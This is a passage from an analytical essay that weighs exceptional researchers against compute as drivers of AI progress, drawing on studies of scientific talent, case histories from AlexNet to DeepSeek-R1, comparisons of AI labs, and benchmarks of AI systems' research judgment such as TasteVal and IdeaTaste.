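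So 63% of the discoveries made had only one discoverer and would have come later without that person. The calculation relies on cases that Merton happened to find, and famous multiples were easier to find than obscure ones. Merton also argued that multiples are more common than they look, because researchers abandon a project when they learn that somebody else has finished it, and correcting for this would lower the 63%.

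Merton thought a genius does the work of many other scientists, though others would have made each of the discoveries without him. In the papers of the physicist Lord Kelvin, he found at least 32 discoveries that other people had also made. It took about 30 other scientists, some of them also very distinguished, to duplicate them.

The objection is also weaker when the question is how fast a field moves. A researcher who finds a method two years before anyone else would have gives the field two more years to use it and build on it, but only one more month if a rival would have found it a month later. Many people could make the next discovery in a crowded topic, so an exceptional researcher probably saves the most time by working on something few others take seriously, though that is also where it is hardest to tell her from someone who is wrong.

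### Twelve opinions about research taste

For AI research, estimates of how much researchers differ come mostly from opinion. The AI Futures Project's model of AI progress assumes that a researcher three standard deviations above the median, roughly the best in a thousand, has 3.7 times the median researcher's research taste, meaning she would make 3.7 times as much progress with the same experiments. The model also assumes that each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same amount, about 1.55.

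The project checked the shape of this curve with a survey that drew 12 responses. It used the answers to calculate how much taste grows per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top, then divided that by the growth per standard deviation between the median and the top. A constant multiplier would give a ratio of 1. The median ratio was 1.01 when "the top" meant the best of 1,000 researchers and 0.95 when it meant the best of 100.

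This is very weak evidence. With 12 answers, a 95% confidence interval for the median runs from about the third-lowest answer to the third-highest. The respondents gave impressions, since nobody had measured the taste of 1,000 researchers, and people in the same field may share the same wrong impression. The modellers advise treating the result with great caution. The answers also cover only the range of human ability, but the model extends the same curve, with some limits, to AI systems far beyond it.

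The multiplier of 1.55 is very close to the 1.6 for Q among physicists. That is mildly reassuring, but citations in physics differ from progress in AI, and the physicists had all stayed in the profession for 20 years.

How a company combines its researchers' judgment matters more than the exact spread. The AI Futures Project's model averages their taste. In a company of 1,000 researchers with this spread, the average taste is about 1.1 times the median, and losing the best researcher lowers it by a quarter of one percent. If the best researcher instead chose everyone's experiments, the company's taste would be 3.7 times the median, more than three times the average. Real companies are somewhere in between, because senior people set directions but can't supervise every experiment. The modellers intended to replace the average with something more realistic but didn't get to it in time.

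### Can anyone spot them early?

A laboratory can use exceptional people only if it can recognize them. The table uses the physicists' figures to estimate how many papers that would take. It assumes that an employer compares 100 candidates by the average success of their papers, measured on a logarithmic scale, and hires the one with the highest average.

| Papers per candidate | Correlation with Q | Typical Q of the person hired, compared with the median |
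|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 1.6 times |
| 5 | 0.73 | 2.3 times |
| 20 | 0.90 | 2.8 times |
| Perfect knowledge | 1.00 | 3.2 times |

Five papers give the employer far more information about a researcher than reviewers seem to have about an untried idea. Judging people may therefore be easier than judging ideas, because a person leaves a record of repeated attempts. But these citations are counted after ten years, so an employer who waited for them could not judge a young researcher until middle age. Early citation counts are noisier, and fame or a well-known employer can inflate them.

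The h-index, a common measure of a scientist's career, is the largest number h for which the scientist has h papers with at least h citations each. Models based on it predict a scientist's future impact poorly, according to Olena, in *Impact Forecasts Cloudy*. They appear to do better than they do because the index can never fall, so someone who has a high one today will still have a high one in ten years, even if she does no more good work.

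Competitions give an earlier signal. Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang argue in *Finding Young Einsteins* that medals in the science Olympiads, which go to about 1,000 students a year, are a strong sign of later scientific achievement. But contests test something narrower than research taste. *Great Mathematicians on Math Competitions and “Genius”* recounts a lecture at the 2001 Olympiad in which Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, described how competition problems differ from research mathematics. A contest problem has a known solution that can be worked out in an afternoon, and somebody else has already decided that it is worth solving.

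Finding talented students doesn't guarantee that they will develop. In a randomized trial of an advanced mathematics course for exceptional students, Gaule and his co-authors found that about half of the students given a place barely took part. Fully engaged students learned a lot, gaining an estimated 0.66 standard deviations, but little in the students' backgrounds predicted who would engage.

Some funders choose people rather than projects despite these difficulties. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) supports selected life scientists for years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. The NIH mostly funds specific projects, with shorter review cycles. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared 73 scientists who joined the HHMI programme between 1993 and 1995 with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants. The HHMI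 scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate and moved more often into new lines of research.

Some of that difference may come from selection, since HHMI's judges may have noticed promise that the publication records used for the comparison did not show. The result could therefore be evidence that experts can recognize talent, or that good researchers do better with freedom and time. These explanations are hard to separate because the funding was not assigned at random.

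An AI laboratory could judge a newcomer's ability faster than a university can, because many of its experiments finish within days. It could set several researchers the same problem and compare their compute multipliers, Jaffe and Sherburn's measure of taste. But exceptional researchers may differ most from good ones in how they choose problems, and it can take years to learn whether a choice was right.

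## What do past breakthroughs and the AI laboratories show?

Most of the evidence about exceptional researchers comes from physics, chemistry and mathematics. Machine learning has a shorter history, but the papers behind its main advances usually report who worked on them and what hardware they used. OpenAI did not publish the method or the compute behind o1, its 2024 reasoning model, so the table instead lists DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released four months later.

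| Advance | Authors | Compute (AlexNet = 1) | Known before | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 3 | 1 | Convolutional networks, training on GPUs | A much larger network, and ways to train it in days |
| Transformer, 2017 | 8 | 50 | Attention added to recurrent networks | Attention without recurrence |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 31 | 670,000 | The design of GPT-2 | Over 100 times the size; learning a task from examples in the prompt |
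| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | nearly 200 | 7 million | Reinforcement learning, step-by-step answers | A published recipe for learning to reason from checked answers |

The compute column gives the number of arithmetic operations in the main training run. Almost all of the last figure comes from training the model that DeepSeek started from. Between AlexNet and GPT-3, the number of authors rose tenfold and the compute 670,000-fold.

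### AlexNet and the Transformer

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes AlexNet, a network with 60 million parameters that trained for five to six days on two gaming graphics cards. AlexNet was entered in a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses allowed per photograph. The winning AlexNet entry missed the right label on 15.3% of photographs, and the runner-up missed it on 26.2%. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, so it took several times the compute that people usually quote, but a single network missed on only 18.2%.

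Few of AlexNet's parts were new. Convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns everywhere in an image, were over twenty years old, and other researchers had already trained them on graphics chips. Krizhevsky and colleagues ranked one change as most important, a simpler rule for how each artificial neuron responds to its input. A small test network with this rule reached the same training error six times faster than one with the usual rule, with the learning rate tuned separately for each. If AlexNet had slowed down as much under the old rule, every training run would have taken about a month. Most of the other changes they measured lowered the error by one or two percentage points at most, so no single change explains AlexNet's eleven-point lead.

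AlexNet looks like the achievement of three people with good judgment and careful methods. It also supports the case for compute, because nobody could have trained such a network in a week on the machines of the 1990s. Krizhevsky and colleagues expected better results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets".

The Transformer is stronger evidence for selection. Most translation systems before it were recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. Each step needs the previous step's result, so extra processors cannot speed up reading a single sentence. Many systems also used attention, which lets a network relate any word directly to any other. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues removed the recurrence and kept the attention.

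"Attention Is All You Need" tested a larger and a smaller version of the Transformer on translation. The larger model used about as much training compute as an earlier recurrent system from Google, but scored 28.4 on a standard English-to-German test, compared with 24.6 for the recurrent system. The smaller model, which took 12 hours to train on eight GPUs, scored 27.3 and beat the best earlier combination of models with about one twenty-third of its compute. On English-to-French, the smaller model scored below its rivals, and only the larger one set a record. Unlike the other cases, this one allows different ideas to be compared at known amounts of compute.

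"Attention Is All You Need" also lists what each of its eight authors did. One proposed replacing recurrence, and others designed the first models and their form of attention. One built and tested "countless model variants", and two spent long days on a software library that greatly sped up the group's research. The idea therefore took a lot of implementation work and many experiments whose compute the paper does not report. The group also wanted a design that could use many processors at once. Such a design becomes more valuable as chips become plentiful, so it is hard to credit the Transformer to selection alone.

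### GPT-3 and models that learn to reason

GPT-3 is the best case for computing power because OpenAI changed little else. It kept GPT-2's design except for the attention patterns, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). The number of parameters rose from 1.5 billion to 175 billion, and the training text grew from 40 to 570 gigabytes. The larger model could learn many new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that researchers at a workshop on the model found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from scaling. One of them said that the project, like a particle accelerator, needed many people with different skills.

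OpenAI still had to decide that a model the size of GPT-3 was worth the money. It trained one before Google did, though Google had invented the Transformer and presumably had at least as many chips. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models, argues that the idea of attempting GPT-3 or o1 is different in kind from the small optimizations researchers work on most days. He describes machine-learning research as messy work in which people explore the data, build intuitions and start expensive training runs based on a hunch.

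OpenAI had evidence for scaling up, since its researchers had already measured how losses fall as models grow. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, describes eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, all trained on the same amount of text. The seven smaller models together needed about a seventh of the largest one's compute. A laboratory can use a series like this to check whether an ability grows with size using relatively little compute, so method deserves some of the credit too.

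The idea behind o1 also built on earlier work. By 2022, researchers knew that language models solve more problems when a prompt asks them to write out intermediate steps. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train a model to produce such reasoning without being prompted. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o, an earlier model, solved 12% of the problems in a hard American school mathematics competition and o1 solved 74%. It also reported that results kept improving with more training and with more time spent reasoning on each problem. Outsiders cannot tell how many other approaches OpenAI had tried or what they cost.

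DeepSeek published much more about R1. Its researchers gave their existing model, DeepSeek-V3, problems in mathematics and programming, had it write several answers to each, and rewarded the answers that a simple program could confirm. The first version used no human examples of reasoning, and its score on the same competition rose from 16% to 71% during training. The researchers also described two approaches that had not worked for them. One used a second model to grade every step of the reasoning, and the other searched through possible steps much as a Go program searches through moves. The method that worked was the simplest of the three, and choosing it looks like good selection.

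But DeepSeek's researchers knew from o1 that the general approach could work, and they had a very large model to start from. The same kind of training brought a 32-billion-parameter model to only 47%. That small model reached 73% when they trained it on R1's answers. A laboratory with only small models would have had much weaker evidence that the method was important.

A university group could have afforded the two graphics cards used to train AlexNet or the eight GPUs used to train the Transformer. The more recent advances, GPT-3's abilities and R1's reasoning, were far easier to see in models that only a well-funded company could train.

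Researchers, however, still have to choose the problem. The blog post *AlphaTensor, Taste, and the Scalability of AI* discusses DeepMind's AlphaTensor, which found faster ways to multiply grids of numbers after researchers recast the task as a game that their existing game-playing methods could handle. The blogger expects skill at choosing and framing problems to limit progress and sees no reason for it to grow with computing power, but this is an opinion based on one success. In 2025, DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a general system that writes and tests programs, improved several multiplication methods without a custom game, so a more general method replaced some of that skill within three years.

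### Did new data do the work?

Jack Morris, an AI researcher, rejects the whole choice between ideas and computers. In Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI*, he lists four breakthroughs, three of which match the cases above, and finds old ideas behind all of them. In his account, each one opened up a new source of data:

- AlexNet learned from the labelled photographs of ImageNet.
- Transformers learned from the text of the web.
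- Chatbots learned from people's ratings of their answers.
- Reasoning models learned from programs that check answers.

He thinks researchers would have found some other network that could learn from the web if the Transformer had not been invented. He mentions a group that spent about a year adjusting an alternative design in hundreds of ways, until it did about as well as a Transformer trained on the same data. He infers that a dataset limits what any design can learn from it.

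Alexander Wissner-Gross used dates to make a similar argument in Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*. He looked at six famous advances between 1994 and 2015, including the chess computer Deep Blue and a program that learned to play Atari games. On average, the main algorithm was about 18 years old when the advance came, and the dataset was less than three years old. He concluded that a lack of good datasets may have held the field back.

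Six chosen examples are weak evidence, and the dates have other explanations. The computers were also new each time, and they would pass his test even more easily than the datasets. In some cases the dataset was also the benchmark used to measure the result. No algorithm could have reached human level on the Atari collection before someone assembled it. Calling each method a "variant" of an older one also leaves out the work that made it usable, such as AlexNet's faster-training neurons.

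The original papers are a bigger problem for Morris's argument. AlexNet's rivals had the same 1.2 million contest photographs, yet averaging the predictions of five AlexNet networks trained only on those photographs gave an error rate of 16.4%, far below the runner-up's. Vaswani and colleagues trained their German translation model on a standard set of 4.5 million sentence pairs that others had already used. New data therefore doesn't explain either system's lead. Gundlach and colleagues' estimates also suggest that a field that had kept using an older network would have needed much more computing power.

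Morris is right that data can hold a field back. Earlier image collections had tens of thousands of pictures, and even with over a million, AlexNet was at risk of memorizing its examples. Lambert cites the same argument with approval. In his own work, a small set of artificial examples meant to teach a model to follow instructions also made it better at mathematics, which he calls a lucky find. Data is also an input, alongside people and compute, and somebody with taste has to pick it. A company can also turn compute into data, as DeepSeek did when it used R1's own checked answers to train it.

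### DeepSeek's small bills

Past breakthroughs show only the ideas that worked, but comparing companies at one moment at least includes some that spent a lot and fell behind. DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, is the usual example of a company that did well with few resources. It had fewer than 200 researchers and engineers when it trained its best-known models, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, preferred gifted recent graduates to experienced hires.

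DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.8 million GPU-hours, which it priced at $2 each, for a total of $5.6 million. The later training that produced R1 added $294,000. DeepSeek used about 2,000 chips for V3, a type NVIDIA had slowed down to comply with American export rules. Meta used 16,000 chips for Llama 3, according to Lambert's article.

These sums cover only the training runs. DeepSeek said in its report that the V3 figure excluded earlier research and trial experiments, and the figure also leaves out salaries. At the developers whose accounts Epoch AI and others have examined, final runs took between about a tenth and a quarter of the research compute. If DeepSeek's share was similar, the research compute for V3 would have cost $25–60 million. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. That is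 nearly 300 times the widely reported V3 figure, but the estimate is uncertain and covers machines that served many purposes.

OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of training on the output of its models. DeepSeek's researchers replied that V3's training text included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, but that they had not included those answers on purpose.

Liang did not think talent had removed DeepSeek's need for chips. He said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on exporting advanced chips to China, not money. DeepSeek has since lost ground. Its R1 model roughly matched o1, but in September 2026 its V4.1 Flash scored 39 on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests, according to VentureBeat. The leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. "Flash" usually marks a lighter model, so DeepSeek's best model may be closer to the leader. A shortage of chips is a plausible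 reason for the decline, but the evidence does not rule out others, such as lost staff or a poor choice of direction.

### xAI and Meta had the chips

Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, took nearly the opposite course. In January 2026, it announced that its Colossus 2 data centre had passed one gigawatt, about the peak electricity demand of San Francisco (The News International, *Elon Musk’s xAI launches world’s first Gigawatt AI supercluster*). In September, Epoch AI still estimated it at slightly less than one gigawatt, but ranked it as the largest AI data centre in operation. That same month, the company's Grok 4.7 trailed the leading models on the Artificial Analysis index.

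So having the largest data centre was not enough to produce the best model. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because rivals spread their chips over many sites and may have more in total. New chips also take months to affect a released model. And xAI was only founded in 2023, so it had to catch up.

The company's results over time give more support to the case for computing power. Grok 4.5, trained on tens of thousands of new chips, scored 16 points more than Grok 4.3 on the index and came fourth, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.5 is so cheap compared to Fable 5 and GPT 5.5* (2026). Musk, quoted in NDTV's *Elon Musk Says SpaceXAI Is Closing In On Anthropic's AI Capabilities*, said it roughly equalled Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and ran much faster. But other things changed besides the chips. The company also described heavy filtering of its training data. The coding company Cursor worked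 on the training too, according to Republic World's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI Launches Grok 4.5 Ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Debut*. The model cost only $0.31 per task on the index, so xAI may have been aiming for a cheap model instead of the highest score.

A shortage of chips is a poor explanation for why Meta fell behind. According to Lambert's article, Meta already had 400,000 GPUs, and Llama 3 had used only 4% of them. Llama 4 still disappointed many users in April 2025, and Meta never released the model's largest version.

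Meta then made several changes at once. It paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new laboratory. It offered some researchers pay packages reported at over $100 million and kept buying chips. Its first Muse model appeared in April 2026, about ten months after Wang arrived. The recovery could be credited to the new people or to the new data centres. If Meta had hired the same people without adding chips, the result would have given some evidence of the value of each, but no company would hold back computing power just to find out.

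### What the research-first companies have shown

Safe Superintelligence was supposed to test Sutskever's belief that the next advance needs ideas more than scale. It has over 50 employees, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*. Singh cites The Economist's figure of about $8 billion in funding, which is up to $160 million per employee. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026) reports that the company used Google's chips before its agreement with NVIDIA. Only its staff is small, so whatever it achieves will not show that compute is unimportant.

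The company had not yet published its research when 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) collected rumours of a first model. One investor had said on a podcast that the model would come out in August. Others hinted that an unnamed smaller laboratory had found a way for models to keep learning after training. Nobody has confirmed this, and Singh's October overview describes the company's aims and funding but no model.

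Other research-first companies have produced a little more. Of the 29 that The Economist counted, fewer than 35% had a commercial product and slightly more than half had published code, often as a demonstration of research. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised $2 billion and released Tinker, a service for customizing AI models. Tinker isn't a new principle of learning, though it may be useful to researchers. Two years is a short time to find such a principle, and neural networks spent decades out of favour before AlexNet, so the lack of results so far is only weak evidence against these companies.

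### Copying, hiring and unpublished failures

Companies learn from each other, so it is hard to credit a result solely to the company that achieved it. In the earlier accounting, a laboratory ran 100 experiments for every useful result. A rival that hears which one worked may need only a few. DeepSeek's low costs are therefore much better evidence of how cheaply a skilled team can build on a known result than of what it costs to find one. Other companies in turn copied the methods DeepSeek published.

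The best researchers also tend to join the laboratories with the most chips. Suppose that ten times the compute triples a laboratory's output, and that the laboratory also attracts people with twice the research taste, which doubles the output again. An outsider who sees six times the output and ten times the compute would calculate an elasticity of output with respect to compute of 0.78, but the true figure for compute alone is 0.48. Success also brings in money for chips, so some companies may have a lot of compute because they had good ideas earlier.

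Failures mostly go unreported, so nobody knows how many there are. DeepSeek's description of two failed approaches is unusual. The larger Transformer took 28 GPU-days to train, but if 200 other groups had each used as much on a new design that failed, the field would have used over 5,600 GPU-days for one success.

Lambert says that laboratories routinely pay for training data that looks practically identical to popular public tests. A company can thus buy part of its position on an index without advancing fundamental research, and a company looking for a new principle may not care about its position.

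Despite all this, it seems fairly clear that a large supply of compute does not guarantee a leading model. A company with many chips should be able to catch up more easily by copying others, and good researchers should want to join it. Meta in 2025 and xAI in 2026 had both advantages and still trailed. No company currently leads without much compute, although DeepSeek came closest for a while.

Neither finding measures the value of one more chip or researcher. Four companies that differ in compute, staff, data, age and aims are too few to separate the effect of each. Safe Superintelligence could provide better evidence than any of them if it published dated results from before NVIDIA's tenfold increase in its compute. Outsiders could then see how far the idea had come on a small budget and how much the extra chips added.

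## Does the answer change when AI systems do the research?

A laboratory that employs people hires researchers and buys chips separately, and it can do little to make a thousand employees better at choosing experiments. An AI researcher runs on chips, so the laboratory can add one by starting another copy of a model. If further training improves the model's judgment, every copy improves at once. All the copies have the same research taste, so the laboratory doesn't have to find its best researcher and get her to direct everyone's work. But the copies may also have the same ideas, which is why Sutskever expected diminishing returns from a server full of copies of himself.

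Companies are already handing some of this work to AI. Anthropic sorts its model development into 378 kinds of task and rates how far AI has taken over each, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. In September 2026 the company said that its Claude models had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though it used its own models to make the ratings. METR, which evaluates AI systems, studied agents inside four leading companies in early 2026. According to Kanke, METR found no evidence that any company relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

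### Testing judgment without programming

Jaffe and Sherburn designed TasteVal to measure an AI system's judgment separately from its programming. They keep its eight tasks secret but have published a similar one that isn't part of the test. In it, the system must choose 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. A fixed program trains a small language model on the selection, and the score is the model's average loss across the languages. The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, and the two languages count equally in the score. Giving every language the same share would mean repeating all the Zulu text more than four times, so the system has to find out how much repetition helps and which pages are worth keeping.

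In the main test, the AI system describes an experiment in words, and a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes all the experiment code, runs it on a single H100 (a data-centre GPU) and reports the results. The system then designs the next experiment. An attempt ends after 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours overall. Jaffe and Sherburn evaluated 20 models from 2023 to 2026, with six attempts per task.

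They also recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field, then worked with the same coding agent under the same limits, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for the models.

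A model with a compute multiplier of 2 reaches the expert's final score in half the GPU time. Many models never reach that score, so Jaffe and Sherburn instead compare how long the model and the expert took to reach the model's final score. If a model finishes with 60 points after 40 hours, and the expert reached 60 points after 4 hours, the model's multiplier is 4 ÷ 40, or 0.1. This comparison can't rank models that score below the expert's first submission, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare the oldest models with GPT-4 and some newer ones with Claude Opus 5.0, then convert the results into multipliers relative to the expert.

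### Reaching the same score sooner

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a compute multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4's multiplier was 0.03 and OpenAI o1's was 0.07, which means the expert needed less than three GPU-hours to match what o1 achieved in 40. Until December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months, with an interval from 1.7 to 5.0. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's attempt, including pay.

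The intervals are wide mainly because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can differ enormously between them. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than the figure for any one model.

Relative to the expert's final score, the models' final scores doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration. This is compatible with the acceleration in the multiplier, because progress on a fixed task usually slows down. Suppose the expert reaches 80 points after 4 hours, 90 after 12 and 100 after 40. A model that finishes with 80 points has a multiplier of 0.1, and one that finishes with 90 has a multiplier of 0.3, so raising the score by an eighth triples the multiplier. Some of the recent acceleration may therefore have come from models reaching the flat part of the expert's curve, where a small improvement in score saves many hours. Those saved hours matter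 to a laboratory that wants to reach a known level of performance sooner, but the final scores are a better guide for one that wants a result nobody has reached.

More compute may also improve an existing model's judgment. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, until it had used a minimum number of tokens. It started writing down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment early, and searched the literature more widely. It became 1.38 times as compute-efficient, while the total cost rose by 53%. The interval for the efficiency estimate runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. If the gain is real, the elasticity of compute efficiency with respect to total cost is about 0.75, which is higher than Sourbut's view of steeply diminishing returns to thinking would suggest.

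A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the earlier results in the same attempt. The simplest prediction is that the score won't change, and random variation between runs limits how accurate any prediction can be. The best models closed about half the gap between the accuracy of that simple prediction and the limit.

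### New combinations and hidden goals

Doing well on TasteVal did not require inventing anything. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model sort 540 final submissions from the tested models by originality. Some submissions adjusted the settings of a known method, some combined published methods, and a few changed a known method's structure. None contained a component that was new to the literature. A search through about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts also found no new components.

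The human experts didn't invent any methods on these tasks either. Of their submissions, 20% adjusted a known method, 72% combined published ones and 8% modified one. TasteVal therefore can't show whether AI systems are worse than people at inventing methods. Because a researcher can get an excellent score without inventing one, a rising multiplier is also weak evidence of progress in fundamental research.

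The models were worse than the best experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest human researchers used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment, so it seldom abandoned an idea partway. TasteVal's scores have little noise by design, so these habits probably do less harm there than in ordinary research.

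Real research also seldom comes with a reliable score. For four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule and the validation data and told the models only that a hidden score existed. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison is unfair to the models, because the experts had seen the scoring rule. Both models made their own tests in almost every attempt. Opus 5.0 often used public data that resembled what it expected in the hidden test, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of the training data, which often predicted the real score poorly.

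Separating judgment from programming doesn't seem to have distorted the results. Opus 4.8 scored 0.84 when it directed the coding agent and 0.80 when it did everything itself. The choice of tasks is a bigger concern. The AI systems are given every problem, every experiment fits on one GPU, and scoring usually takes less than ten minutes. The tasks are kept secret so that companies can't train on them, which also prevents outsiders from checking whether the tasks suit AI systems unusually well.

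### Many agents with similar ideas

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) let AI agents choose the research problem. They gave agents built on six language models the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of AI research, such as code generation, and the agents wrote more than 90,000 research proposals. The researchers compared these with papers that people published in the same areas between January and August 2026. An AI judge checked whether a proposal shared a paper's problem, motivation, approach, research plan and type of contribution, and rarer matches counted for more.

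The researchers compared the human papers with one another in the same way, to measure how much people's ideas normally overlap. On average, the agents' overlap with the human papers was 18% of that level for ideas and 26% for the literature they cited. The agents found the same problems as people much more often than the same solutions. In one case, running a very large network was slow because parts of it had to be fetched from memory. The human researchers retrained the network to reuse parts it had recently fetched, while one AI agent proposed leaving the network unchanged and predicting which parts it would need.

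Adding agents helped little. Zhong and colleagues made some groups of 300 proposals 3.8 to 17 times larger, so that they equalled the number of human papers. The number of matches rose slowly and levelled off well below the human level.

Repetition is probably part of the reason. When agents running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose their own topics, their ideas scored between 13 and 19 out of 100 for variety, compared with 84 to 88 for the human papers. Assigning topics and letting the agents look up one another's proposals raised the score to between 52 and 63. Agents running another model, K2 Horizon, came close to human variety in one area but still matched less than a tenth as many human ideas as the human papers did. So a laboratory can make its agents' ideas more varied without making them more like the ideas people pursue.

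Similarity to human ideas is a doubtful measure of taste, however. Of the six models, Llama 4 Scout matched the largest number of human ideas but got the lowest ratings from human reviewers. A proposal that matches no paper could also be a good idea that everyone else has missed.

To check this, Zhong and colleagues asked 11 reviewers to score 192 documents without telling them which came from AI. The AI proposals averaged 50 out of 100 for expected success, and the human papers averaged 71. The AI proposals without a human counterpart scored lowest, at 47, which suggests that most of them were not overlooked opportunities. But the reviewers correctly identified 86% of the AI proposals, so they may have marked them down for coming from AI. The human ideas had also already been filtered, since researchers seldom publish ideas that fail. And in the study by Si and colleagues, reviewers' opinions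 of untested proposals did not predict the results well.

Zhong and colleagues tested larger groups only with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, both light models. Kanke used several of the strongest models and found similar repetition on a smaller scale. On one paper, all four of the larger models started with the same check of a mathematical argument, whether they worked alone or in a team. Across seven papers, the six models proposed 415 small experiments. AI judges considered 194 of them sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way.

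Kanke compared single AI agents with teams in a small test of whether adding AI researchers helps. In a team, two copies of a model proposed experiments, a third criticized them and a fourth made the final choice. Teams produced 2.7 good experiments out of every five and single agents 2.0, a difference that could be due to chance. Because teams cost 56% more, they produced slightly fewer good experiments per dollar.

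The choice of model made a clearer difference. About three in five experiments from the four larger models were good, compared with about one in five from the two smaller models. In one case, running more experiments nearly made up for the lower success rate. Teams running the small model GPT-6 Luna produced 25 good experiments per $100, compared with 28 from teams running the much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol. But the Sol teams produced more unusual good experiments for the same money.

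### Other tests of research judgment

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) used two case studies. According to Kanke, they found that agents are poor at judging when they have enough evidence. Two cases are too few to show how common this weakness is.

AI systems do better at choosing the next step in research that is already under way. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of research decisions made by Claude and by the company's researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from half the time for Claude models from 2025. Anthropic has an interest in the result, but it is consistent with TasteVal, which also measures decisions within a project.

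Models seem much worse at guessing which proposals experts will like. Baig, Joren and Benton tested this in *TASTE*, which Anthropic published in August 2026. Kanke reports that the AI judges matched experts' preferences among safety research proposals little better than chance. Disagreement among experts may partly explain this, since the experts who compared pairs of ideas for Wen and colleagues barely agreed with one another.

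### When progress sustains itself

If better AI systems speed up the research that produces the next ones, progress could keep accelerating even with a fixed number of people and chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration and give a condition for it:

return to research × gain in research effort from capability × gain in capability from algorithms > 1

They estimated the return to research at about 1, which means that doubling research effort eventually doubles algorithmic efficiency. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one scale. Doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points on this index, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same.

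To keep the cycle going, those 4.5 points must double the effective research effort, so that algorithmic efficiency can double again. Each point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which appeared in February 2025, when studies of AI's effect on programmers had found no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also note that staff time is only one input to research, so making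 people four times as productive makes research less than four times as fast. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they think the gain per point is growing.

Even below the threshold, AI researchers can make progress much faster. At 9% per point, each improvement in algorithms leads to another about 56% as large. Together, including the original, these improvements add up to about 2.3 times the original one.

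The threshold also depends heavily on the return to research, and published estimates of algorithmic progress imply values for it from 0.4 to 2.1. At 2.1, each point would have to add only about 7%, which the estimated 9% exceeds. At 0.4, each point would have to add nearly 40%. The gap between 15% and 9% is therefore a weak reason to rule out self-sustaining acceleration.

### Better taste as a second channel

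In Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, a more capable AI helps because each unit of compute spent on running it does more research work. They leave research taste to future work. Jaffe and Sherburn add it as a separate effect, in which better taste also makes each unit of experimental compute yield more. On TasteVal, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled for every 4.6 points on the capabilities index since December 2025. They count this as an increase of about 15% per point in effective experimental compute. In a laboratory where AI does all the research, the condition becomes

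(share of spending on experiments × 0.151) + (share of spending on AI researchers × γ) > 0.154

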